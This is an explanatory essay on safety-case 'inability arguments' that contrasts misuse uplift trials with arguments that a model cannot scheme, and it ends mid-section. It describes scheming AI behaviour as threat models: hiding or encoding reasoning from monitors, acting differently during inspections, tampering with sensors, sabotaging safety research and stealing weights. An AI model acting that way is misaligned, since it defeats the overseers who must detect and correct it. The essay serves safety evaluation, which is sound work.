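# Inability arguments against AI misuse and against AI misalignment: how they differ

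## What an inability argument is, and why there are two kinds

In an inability argument, a developer claims that an AI system is safe to use because it lacks the capabilities needed to cause serious harm. If that is true, it hardly matters who gets hold of the system or what it would do given the chance. The argument has two versions. For misuse, the developer claims that the model adds little to what a human attacker could already do. For misalignment, where the AI itself pursues harm against its developer's wishes, the developer claims that the model could not do the harm by itself even if it tried.

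Inability arguments usually appear inside a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry, and the car, aerospace and healthcare industries have since adopted them. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into the objectives that the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer's argument persuades them otherwise.

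Buhl and colleagues sketch such a case for a chatbot open to anyone with a free account. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. The developer must write a new case once the model has improved past a set buffer, which includes a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work through many steps). They offer the case only as an illustration, and it is hard to see how test results on a chatbot could ever support a probability that small. Still, an inability argument has to connect test scores to an outcome in the world.

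Feakins and colleagues doubt that AI developers have borrowed the safety case method properly. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights are one check among many. Safety cases for AI mostly begin when the model is finished. This criticism applies especially to inability arguments, which rest almost entirely on tests of a finished model. A partial answer is that a model too weak to do harm is safe however carelessly its developers built it. But testing is the only way to know that it is too weak, so the tests have to be very good.

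### The standard argument, step by step

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) gave the inability argument the form that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute later built on. They want to establish that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if someone ran it on unmonitored servers with a great deal of computing power, or published its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download.

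An inability argument rests on two premises. The first is that if the system could do the harmful thing, it could also do some safer task that tests the same ability. The second is that it cannot do the safer task. It follows that the system cannot do the harmful thing. The rest of the argument supports one or the other of these premises.

The developer first decides which outcomes are unacceptable. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, then lists strategies that could cause those outcomes if nothing restrained the system. This produces a set of threat models, which describe who or what would cause a harm, by which steps and with which resources. In one example from Clymer and colleagues, terrorists who want a biological weapon ask a chatbot for detailed instructions.

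Nobody can safely test the real harm directly, so the red team designs a proxy task, chosen so that failing it is evidence of being unable to carry out that harm. For the terrorists, the suggested proxy is to score above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development. The proxy has to be something that the strategy requires. If a model that scored 40% could still help a terrorist through the hardest step, then scoring below 50% would not be evidence of inability.

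Running the model on proxy tasks is a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do rather than what it tends to do, so a refusal doesn't count as a failure. One success proves that the model has the capability, but a failure might only mean that the testers wrote a bad prompt or that the model held back. Clymer and colleagues therefore require the model to fail even after fine-tuning, which is further training on the task. They prefer supervised fine-tuning, in which red-teamers perform the task and the model trains on their demonstrations. Failure after reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts, is weaker evidence of inability because the model may never produce a success to reward.

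This adds another premise, that fine-tuning reliably draws out whatever the model can do. Fine-tuning might fail to do so if the demonstrations are too few or too alike, if the training run goes wrong, or if the model can do the task by a route that no demonstrator took. A sufficiently advanced model might even resist the training. Clymer and colleagues think developers could run such tests immediately, but they concede that researchers do not yet understand well when this premise holds.

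The model must also keep failing throughout the deployment window, the period the safety case covers, and it can gain abilities in that time. A model that keeps learning from its conversations might talk to hundreds of biology professors and piece together steps it hadn't known. Outsiders can train a published model further or build better scaffolding for it. Retesting helps only if the developer still controls the weights and can withdraw the model. Otherwise the developer needs a wide safety margin, which it can show by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task and finding that it fails those too.

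The last premise is that the red team is roughly as inventive as whoever might actually try to cause the harm. The developer has to argue for this because the red team will miss some strategies.

### One claim, two adversaries

In this scheme, those who might try to cause harm include the AI itself. Clymer and colleagues write of strategies that "users and/or AI systems" could pursue, and a single conclusion covers both. Their example threats include terrorists, but also AI systems that survive and copy themselves on the internet until they have amassed money. The proxy task for this threat is to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, through a web browser. In another example, AI systems break into a laboratory's servers to steal the weights of a more powerful model. Buhl and colleagues use similarly broad wording. The system in their sketch is too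 weak to cause serious harm "even if it attempts to", which describes an AI acting on its own account, though the setting they have in mind is a public chatbot with many human users.

The two kinds of inability argument need different evidence for the premise about the red team. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer find out who the human attackers might be, what resources they have and how badly they want a catastrophe, to argue that the red team is a match for them. To argue that the red team is a match for the AI, the developer would test how well the AI can plan. These are separate investigations, so the red team could prove a match for one and not the other.

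A year later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) made the distinction explicit. It sorts risks partly by who has bad intent, since defences against a bad human differ from defences against a bad AI. In misuse, the adversary is a user who intentionally has the AI system cause harm, and in misalignment it is the AI system itself, which knowingly causes harm. In both cases the harm is against the developer's intent. The paper also names mistakes and structural risks, which have no single adversary, but sets them aside. The categories can overlap, since a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights.

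Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly in that definition. It covers any harmful output that results from something in the system or its training that the designers would not endorse, even if the system could not put that cause into words. An AI that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral has made a mistake, whereas one that flatters users because human raters rewarded flattery in training is misaligned, though mildly. Inability arguments are about severe misalignment, above all scheming, which is the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend.

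The question "could this system cause a catastrophe?" becomes two questions, depending on who the adversary is. For misuse, the question is whether access to the model would significantly enhance someone's ability to cause severe harm, relative to the tools they already have. For misalignment, it is whether the system could cause severe harm if it were trying to. For example, a model that explains virology superbly but can't keep track of a task longer than a few steps might greatly help a terrorist who has a laboratory, yet be unable to cause severe harm on its own.

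Some evidence can support both kinds of argument. Shah and colleagues reason that a model too weak at hacking to be dangerous when skilled people use it is probably also too weak to do damage by hacking on its own. Question sets and agent tasks, in which the model works through a job with tools, can inform either argument. A human uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a hard task with the model's help, is relevant only to misuse. A misaligned AI would need some abilities that a model helping a terrorist would not. It would have to understand its own situation, grasp that hiding its aims or gaining power would further them, and act subtly enough that its overseers did not notice. If tests show that a model lacks these abilities, the developer has an inability argument against misalignment that does not depend on which harm is at issue.

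The two questions also require different care in testing. To test for dangerous misuse capabilities, Shah and colleagues want testers to put in about as much effort as a motivated attacker would. They cite work in which tool use, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark up to twentyfold, so a low-effort test can badly understate the performance an attacker would get. Tests for misalignment capabilities must also account for the possibility that the model has an incentive to fail.

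### Inability among the other arguments for safety

Clymer and colleagues list inability first among four families of argument, which they explain with the analogy of protecting a diamond from a robber. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk. In a control argument, the robber is in jail. The AI system might cause a catastrophe if it were free, but monitoring, isolation or other restrictions prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber does not steal. The system could do the harm but robustly behaves as its developers intend. In a deference argument, the head of the security firm vouches for the diamond's safety, and humans likewise accept the word of a credible AI adviser that other AI systems are safe. Later writers often use a shorter list. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), for example,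 lists inability, control and alignment as its three levels.

A model that refuses still has the capability, though refusal is easy to mistake for inability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which the claim that a system is incapable of serious harm, however anyone modifies or uses it, is supported by training the model to refuse forbidden instructions. This training does not support the claim because, as Shah and colleagues note, fine-tuning can easily remove such safeguards. They therefore treat refusal training as a mitigation within a control case.

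Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on the four families in order as AI grew more powerful. In March 2024 they wrote that the AI systems of the day still seemed utterly incapable of causing a catastrophe in any plausible environment. They predicted that this would stop being true before AI advanced much further, since a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities on their list. By April 2025, Shah and colleagues warned that the inability case against misalignment might soon stop applying.

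One of the two inability arguments can fail while the other still holds. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, has one group of capability levels for misuse, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. It has another for machine-learning research and misalignment, which includes a level for stealth and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is, where it is running and who is watching). Google deems a model that reaches none of the levels acceptable to develop and deploy, which is effectively an inability argument. If a model reaches a misuse level, Google takes into account what other public models already offer, and its safeguards must reduce the risk before external deployment but not before internal use. For misalignment, the safeguards must also reduce the risk before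 high-risk internal deployment, because the model itself could cause harm there even though few outsiders could misuse it.

| | Misuse inability argument | Misalignment inability argument |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A human user who intends harm | The AI system itself |
| Comparison point | What the attacker could do without the model, using existing tools and other models | No human baseline: whether the system could carry the harm through alone |
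| Capabilities at issue | Knowledge and skill that would help a person, for instance in biology or hacking | Skill at the harmful task, plus planning, situational awareness and stealth |
| Typical evidence | Question sets, agent tasks, human uplift trials | Agent tasks, tests of stealth and situational awareness, checks for deliberate underperformance |
| Setting | Chiefly external deployment, and theft or publication of the weights | External deployment and use inside the developer's own company |

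## Misuse: showing that a model adds little to what an attacker can already do

To argue that a model is too weak for serious misuse, a developer compares how much harm attackers would probably cause with and without it. The argument can hold even if the attackers are dangerous and the model contains a great deal of knowledge, as long as access to the model adds little harm. The amount added depends on uplift, which is how much the model increases an attacker's chance of success. Uplift is relative to a baseline, which is what the attacker could achieve without the model, using search engines, books, other tools and other models.

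### The arithmetic of uplift

For any one class of attacker, the harm that the model adds in a year is:

number of attackers × (chance of success with the model − chance of success at baseline) × harm from one success

The developer works this out for each class and adds up the results. The figures in this table are invented and are based on each attacker making one attempt a year.

| Attackers (invented figures) | Chance at baseline | Chance with the model | Expected successes a year at baseline | Expected successes a year with the model | Added by the model |
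|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 novices | 0.1% | 0.15% | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 expert groups | 20% | 20% | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The experts here cause most of the harm, but the model adds nothing to the harm they cause. This could be true even if the model performed at expert level on every test, because the experts may already know whatever they could learn from it. Each novice remains very unlikely to succeed even with the model, but there are so many novices that the model adds one success every two years. If each success killed 1,000 people, the model would add 500 expected deaths a year.

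Small changes in these inputs matter a lot. If the expert groups' chance rose from 20% to 22.5%, that alone would add another 0.5 successes a year. No one could measure changes this small directly. By a common rule of thumb, a trial would need about 80,000 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.15%. Researchers therefore set easier tasks, which more people can complete, and have to assume that the results carry over to the real harm.

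The formula also holds the number of attackers and the harm from each success fixed. If more people might attempt an attack because they have the model, or a successful attack might do more harm, the developer has to multiply the number of attackers, the success rate and the harm per success, and compare the results with and without the model. The difference in success rates alone would miss part of the effect.

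Working with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, built a fuller version of this calculation, which they call an uplift model. An attacker's chance of success in their model depends on how long the attacker keeps trying. Experts on the threat estimate two things: how the chance of success grows with time, and how much time attackers are willing to spend. The risk is then

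R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) describes how attackers' time investments are distributed. The developer calculates R once for a world without the AI assistant and once for a world with it. The uplift is the difference.

The table's percentages for novices could arise as follows (these figures are also invented). Suppose three quarters of novices give up after a month and the rest persist for a year. Without the model, nobody succeeds within a month and 0.4% succeed within a year, so the average across all novices is 0.1%. With the model, 0.02% succeed within a month and 0.54% within a year, so the average is 0.15%. The persistent quarter accounts for 70% of the added risk, so the result depends heavily on the estimate of how long attackers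 persist.

Clymer and colleagues designed their calculation for a model that gives meaningful uplift without safeguards, and they say such uplift rules out an inability argument. They use the calculation to check whether safeguards bring the added risk back down. But a developer could apply the same subtraction to a version of the model without safeguards. If the difference is below the tolerable level, the developer has an inability argument. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* similarly describes inability cases as arguments that the model's capabilities pose no unacceptable risk even without mitigation.

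The output is only a rough estimate. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They concede that some of its assumptions are false, including that the number of attempts stays fixed and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They hope to make up for this by choosing pessimistic values. The equation is useful mainly because developers who use it must state how many attackers they have in mind and how determined those attackers are.

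### A template for cyberattacks

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show how a developer could make this argument about hacking. The overall claim is that the model poses "no unacceptable cyber risk". They left this threshold qualitative because they thought nobody could yet reliably evaluate a quantitative one. They then break the claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test.

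Goemans and colleagues begin by separating conventional cyberattacks from novel ones. Experience with conventional attacks lets a developer list the main dangers and test for them. Nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that doesn't exist yet, so the developer promises to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case if they appear, and take the model offline quickly in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues admit that harm might outpace the monitoring, and that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product. This part of what is supposed to be an inability argument therefore depends on the developer's vigilance.

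For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer should at least test the risk models that require the least sophisticated capabilities. Goemans and colleagues reason that if the AI model cannot enable even those attacks, it is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere.

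The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the player has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set covers discovering vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them. To interpret the scores, evaluators need to measure how well a technical non-expert and a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up, each perform with internet search alone. "Cannot uplift" then means that the non-expert still does not reach the apprentice's level with the model's help.

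Testers can then have a person attempt the challenges while chatting with the model, or have the model attempt them as an agent, with or without hints from an evaluator. The agent tests matter for misuse because a technically skilled attacker could build an agent that performs better than the attacker would by chatting with the model. Testers should match their effort to the attacker's, so modest effort may be enough when the attacker is unsophisticated. To match a capable state, testers should give the model tools and fine-tune it, but the state might still have better training data in a private collection of software vulnerabilities.

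Goemans and colleagues include defeaters, reasons to doubt a step, throughout the template. For example, attackers and governments may keep some methods secret, so the list of risk models could be incomplete. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model happens to fail. Adding up scores on separate exercises might miss what happens when someone combines the skills.

The definition of "cannot uplift" makes the claim testable, but it has a further weakness, which is that a model can meet it and still add harm. Suppose a model makes every non-expert 50% more likely to succeed without turning any of them into an apprentice. It meets the definition, but with 1,000 non-experts and a 0.1% baseline it adds 0.5 successes a year, the same number as in the table. A model that let non-experts attack ten times as often, with no more skill, would also meet the definition. Goemans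 and colleagues recognise the problem of scale and frequency but leave it to future research. Until someone solves it, a developer who uses skill tiers must argue separately that improvements within a tier don't matter.

### Knowledge tests, automated tasks and trials with people

Developers can use three kinds of evidence to support a misuse inability argument, and the cheapest to run is a knowledge test. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%.

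Failing a good knowledge test is decent evidence of inability, because a model cannot teach an attacker what it doesn't know. But models now mostly pass, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* charts how quickly they have approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind. A high score does not establish uplift, since the same facts might be easy to find online or useless without practice. Epoch AI judged that the existing tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but largely because the tests reveal so little. A developer making an inability argument is therefore in a poor position, since the burden of proof is on the developer.

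In automated tasks, the model has to do part of the work itself, such as exploiting a vulnerability or designing a piece of DNA. These tasks test whether it can apply what it knows over several steps, and evaluators can easily repeat them for each new model. But the score only measures how the model performs on its own, and an attacker using the model might do better or worse.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared models alone with people who used them. They gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with access to models were about 4.2 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four sets with expert scores, the assisted novices beat experts who had used the internet. Yet the models often did better alone than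 with a novice, so automated tests can overstate what a novice would get out of a model. They might well understate what an expert would get, since an expert could direct the model better and catch its errors.

Trials like this one measure uplift most directly, but they are expensive and hard to run well. This one had 57 participants. Ten, without scientific backgrounds, alternated between working with and without models, while the other 47 mostly did one coding task each. Everyone knew which condition they were in, and a few participants found some of the questions posted in full online. The main effect is large enough that these problems probably don't explain it away, but they make its exact size uncertain.

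A trial can also test planning rather than question answering. Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had its model Claude. Anthropic chose the internet for comparison because it is the most easily accessible alternative. Zhang and colleagues report that these trials found notable uplift for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, and contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to it. However, a good plan is still several steps from a weapon, and most people who write one have never had to carry it out.

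Some researchers doubt that trials should try to establish whether uplift exists. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes how researchers tried to develop a trial protocol with volunteers, then gave up on statistical hypothesis tests. They prefer a detailed description of how AI changes what people do, partly because they think such studies do not currently feed into a "go/no-go" decision. But a developer who justifies a release with an inability argument does face such a decision. Description is still valuable, because a success rate alone doesn't explain why people failed.

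### A randomized trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether models help novices with physical laboratory work. The study, run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

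The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and some safety training, but nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with models did (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%), a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

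Other results from the trial suggest that the AI models may have helped. The group with access to them did better at four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without access, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The group with access also had a higher completion rate on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that access made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the AI models might have hindered people somewhat or more than doubled their chances.

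A null result of this kind does not show that the uplift was zero. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models, but far fewer people succeeded in both groups. They calculate that, at the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, concludes that there is "some confidence there was not a large effect".

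Whether this is enough for an inability argument depends on how much uplift the developer can tolerate. Suppose the pooled ratio applies to the 1,000 hypothetical novices, who each have a 0.1% chance of success at baseline. The central estimate would add 0.42 successes a year, the top of the interval would add 1.62, and the bottom would prevent 0.26. If society should accept at most 0.5 additional successes a year, the trial can't show whether the model stays within that limit. The assumption that the ratio applies to these novices may not hold either, because a model might help much more, or much less, with a project at which almost everyone fails than with a task at which many succeed.

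The trial's design also doesn't suit a developer's inability argument. Hong and colleagues wanted to learn whether models help, so they started by assuming no effect and looked for evidence against it. A developer making an inability argument should instead decide in advance how much uplift would be too much, then show that even the top of the interval is below that level. Otherwise, the easiest way to get a reassuring result would be to run a small, noisy trial. Hong and colleagues caution against using their findings to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models.

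Why the participants failed also matters. One explanation was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and that text conveys badly. If so, better models might not change much. To check this, researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on the step where participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join, which they could do entirely on a computer.

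The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 made the right DNA, which suggested that the others had failed at the lab work. But many of the 56 had ordered several wrong pieces along with the correct ones. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people with a workable plan, of whom the 12 successes are 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues infer that mistakes by the models explain part of the low uplift. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written prompts better.

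This makes the trial weak evidence about current models, and nobody seems to have published a randomized laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. Other evidence suggests that uplift can be large. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes a result from AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*: non-experts with models were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write feasible protocols for recovering a virus. Writing a feasible protocol is much easier than carrying it out, so this is compatible with what Hong and colleagues found. But Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that bad plans were one thing that held novices back, so better plans could well lead to more successes in the lab.

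### Assumptions about the attacker, the baseline and the model

Any result about uplift applies only to the kind of attacker in the study. In AISI's uplift model, a novice is an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A finding about novices doesn't cover a trained microbiologist, or a group with a million dollars and a laboratory. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, an essay responding to the trial by Hong and colleagues, argues that novices are the wrong group to study if the concern is a threat to humanity's survival. It argues that experts matter more and that models will help them first.

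Experts are much more likely than novices to succeed without a model's help, so a small relative improvement in their chances can add as much harm as a larger one among novices. Because experts have less to gain from explanations of things they already know, a model is more likely to help them by saving months of work or filling a gap in a neighbouring field. A test of whether novices can complete a basic procedure would miss both. Some developers have already shifted their attention to experts. *Review of the CB risk determination* notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as significantly helpful to people with basic technical backgrounds who seek known chemical or biological weapons, so its assessment of a recent model concentrates on what the model could do for experts.

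The baseline also changes as other models are released. Hong and colleagues blocked their comparison group from using any language model, including the AI summaries in search results. That is the right comparison for measuring how much language models as a whole have added, but it may not be right for a company deciding whether to release another one, because an attacker could use a rival's model instead. Google's policy of taking account of what other public models offer follows this reasoning.

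However, a baseline that includes other models can hide a large total increase in what attackers can do. Suppose that each new model raises a novice's chance of success by 10% relative to the previous model. Every developer could truthfully claim that its model added little, but after ten releases the novice's chance would be about 2.6 times what it was at the start. The argument also assumes that existing models are as useful to an attacker in practice as the new one, which may not be true of a capable model with strong safeguards. Some of the existing models also will not remain available, because a company can withdraw a model that it hosts, although it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

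Even one model generation can make a noticeable difference, at least outside biology. In a pilot reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked people to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models to help, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was an early test on a task unrelated to misuse, so the figure can't be applied to misuse, but a developer could use the same design to measure how much a new model helps compared with its predecessor as well as with the internet.

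The argument also assumes that the attacker can use the model freely, so safeguards should not restrict participants in a trial. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the safeguards stayed on, but 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

### What the human supplies

A misuse inability argument assumes that a person will do everything the model can't. The person has the goal, keeps to it for months, does the physical work and hides it from the police, suppliers and neighbours. The argument therefore can't rely on the model having no aims of its own, and it can't rely on the model being unable to hold a pipette, losing track of long projects or being very bad at hiding what it was doing.

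The trials reproduce only some of this division of labour. Participants in the study by Hong and colleagues did the lab work themselves, but the researchers provided the laboratory and the materials. The participants also didn't have to hide what they were doing or join the separate tasks into one continuous project. Real attackers would have to do all of this, so fewer of them might succeed than in the trial. But they might also be more determined than paid volunteers, have longer than eight weeks, and work with a friend who knows some biology. A low success rate in the trial doesn't by itself show that the trial exaggerates or understates the danger.

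The person must also correct the model's mistakes. Joe Torres, one of the researchers on the trial, told reporters that the models often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to notice a wrong answer or to ask the right follow-up question. People who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to the models. An expert with the same models would probably have caught more of the errors. A model's unreliability is therefore a barrier for novices, but the barrier weakens as models make fewer mistakes, even if their knowledge of biology does not improve.

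The argument treats the human as the source of intent and the model as a tool that doesn't pursue harm itself. Clymer and colleagues have to defend this assumption when they claim that their assistant will behave in use as it did in testing. They defend it partly by arguing that the assistant cannot cause large-scale harm autonomously. Uplift trials don't test whether the assistant can do this, so a developer who relies on the claim needs separate evidence about what the model could do without a human attacker.

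## Misalignment: showing that a model could not do the harm by itself

To cause serious harm, a misaligned model would have to rely on its own abilities and access, meaning the tools, credentials, data and permissions it has while running. It might trick or hire people, but it would have no human attacker to do what it can't.

In the inability argument against misalignment, the baseline chance of success is zero, because nobody would carry out the model's plans if the model didn't exist. A misuse argument subtracts what attackers could achieve without the model, but if a misaligned model tries to sabotage its developer's research, its whole chance of success counts as added risk.

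A developer can't dismiss the risk of misalignment by pointing out that other models have the same abilities, as it might in a misuse argument. If a rival's model could sabotage the company that built it, a second model with the same ability adds a risk of sabotage at another company.

Some tests of misaligned models do compare them with people, but only to measure skill. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) considers how an AI system might manipulate the staff of the company that built it. The paper suggests comparing the system's success with that of humans to judge whether its ability is significant. A model that was worse at manipulation than a human might still succeed with someone, and all of that risk would come from the model.

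### Three conditions for harm from scheming

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) gave the first detailed statement of the argument in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*. They call a system scheming if its goals differ from those its developers intended, it hides those goals or its capabilities from its overseers, and it follows plans with several steps instead of merely reacting. The goal can be anything the system has a reason to conceal. Earlier writers used the word for a strategy that a model might follow during training, but Balesni and colleagues also include scheming that begins during deployment, for example because of something the system reads while it works.

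They break the risk down as follows:

P(harm) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, given that it can) × P(harm, given that it schemes)

"Harm" here means an unacceptable outcome at any point in the system's life, including training, testing and use inside the company before release. For example, before any member of the public has used a model, it could secretly poison the training data of its successor or significantly delay progress in safety research.

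The probabilities represent the developer's uncertainty. Whether a finished model can scheme is a fact about that model, but the developer has only imperfect tests for it. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Can scheme | Will scheme, given that it can | Harm, given that it schemes | P(harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's best estimates | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Bad goals assumed | 0.2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
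| Bad goals assumed, with better evidence that the model can't scheme | 0.02 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

An inability argument has to hold even if the model's goals are bad, so the developer can't use the middle term of 10% to lower the risk estimate. Setting that term to 1 raises the risk tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01. To bring it back to 0.001 without making any claim about the model's goals, the developer needs better evidence about what the model can do. The last row shows one way to do this, and the other would be to cut the chance of harm, given scheming, from 0.05 to 0.005.

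Setting the middle term to 1 is pessimistic, but a lower figure is hard to establish. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes tests of whether models will sabotage safety research, which is evidence about what they would do rather than what they can do. The results were somewhat reassuring, but the tests could have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it.

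A developer can also easily underestimate the chance of harm given scheming. A model that can scheme is probably more capable in general than one that can't, so the developer has to estimate this chance assuming the model is one of the capable ones. If no model could do the harm unless it could also scheme, then with the figures above, the overall chance that the model could do the harm is 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01. A developer who mistook this overall chance for the chance given scheming would multiply 0.2 by 0.01 and get 0.002, a fifth of the correct answer.

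Balesni and colleagues use the formula mainly to organise the possible arguments, because they think risk estimates from current methods would very likely be miscalibrated. In a *scheming inability* argument, the developer claims that the model probably can't scheme. In a *harm inability* argument, the developer claims that scheming would probably not lead to harm because the model is too weak. Monitoring and other restrictions also make harm less likely, but an inability argument has to work without them.

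### Scheming inability

To argue that a model can't scheme, the developer tries to show that it lacks what Balesni and colleagues call scheming reasoning, the basic ability to come up with scheming as a strategy and carry it out in at least some settings. Given a goal and a strong incentive to scheme, a model with this ability can recognise that its overseer has opposing goals and can affect whether it succeeds. It can also see that it should respond, and then do so by playing along for the time being, evading or disabling the oversight, or changing what the overseer wants.

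Suppose a model runs a factory to produce as much as possible, and inspectors will impose a speed limit if they find the machines running too fast. A model capable of scheming reasoning might slow the machines during inspections, tamper with the speed sensors, or persuade the inspectors that the limit is unnecessary. A model without this ability would run the machines too fast in front of the inspectors, who would then impose the limit.

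Balesni and colleagues distinguish three forms of scheming reasoning by how easily an overseer could detect it. Visible reasoning appears in the model's output, where a person or another AI system can read it. Obfuscated reasoning also appears in the output, but disguised, perhaps in a code the monitor doesn't recognise. With hidden reasoning, the monitor has no intermediate text to read, either because nobody monitors the model's scratchpad or because the model plans entirely in its internal activations.

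An argument that a model is unable to scheme can hold in one setting and fail in another. If a model can scheme only by writing out its reasoning, it can't scheme in a job where it may answer only yes or no. The argument fails if the same model is given a private scratchpad.

Tests for scheming reasoning are relevant to every harm that requires scheming, but Shah and colleagues expect models to pass them earlier than tests for particular harms. Changing behavior while an inspector is present takes far less skill than building a biological weapon. They conclude that developers can't ultimately rely on scheming tests alone.

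A developer could also set a higher threshold for the capabilities a model would need to do harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* does this in its inability argument for a Gemini coding agent. Under this argument, the agent would need both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most capable humans to cause unacceptable harm by scheming, so the developer has to show only that it lacks one of them. The argument could still hold for a model that can reason about scheming, because the model might carry out a scheme too clumsily to meet the stealth threshold.

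The stealth requirement comes from an analogy with people. Humans can't cause unacceptable harm under ordinary oversight unless they are extremely stealthy, so by analogy AI systems can't either. This is plausible if overseers watch an AI system as closely as they would an employee. But an agent that writes far more code than any employee might need less stealth, because its reviewers would have less time for each line.

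### Whether a model that can't scheme is safe

The formula counts only harm from scheming, so it gives zero for any model that can't scheme, whatever else that model might do. To conclude that the model is safe from misalignment, the developer needs the extra premise that a model without scheming reasoning is very unlikely to cause the harms in question.

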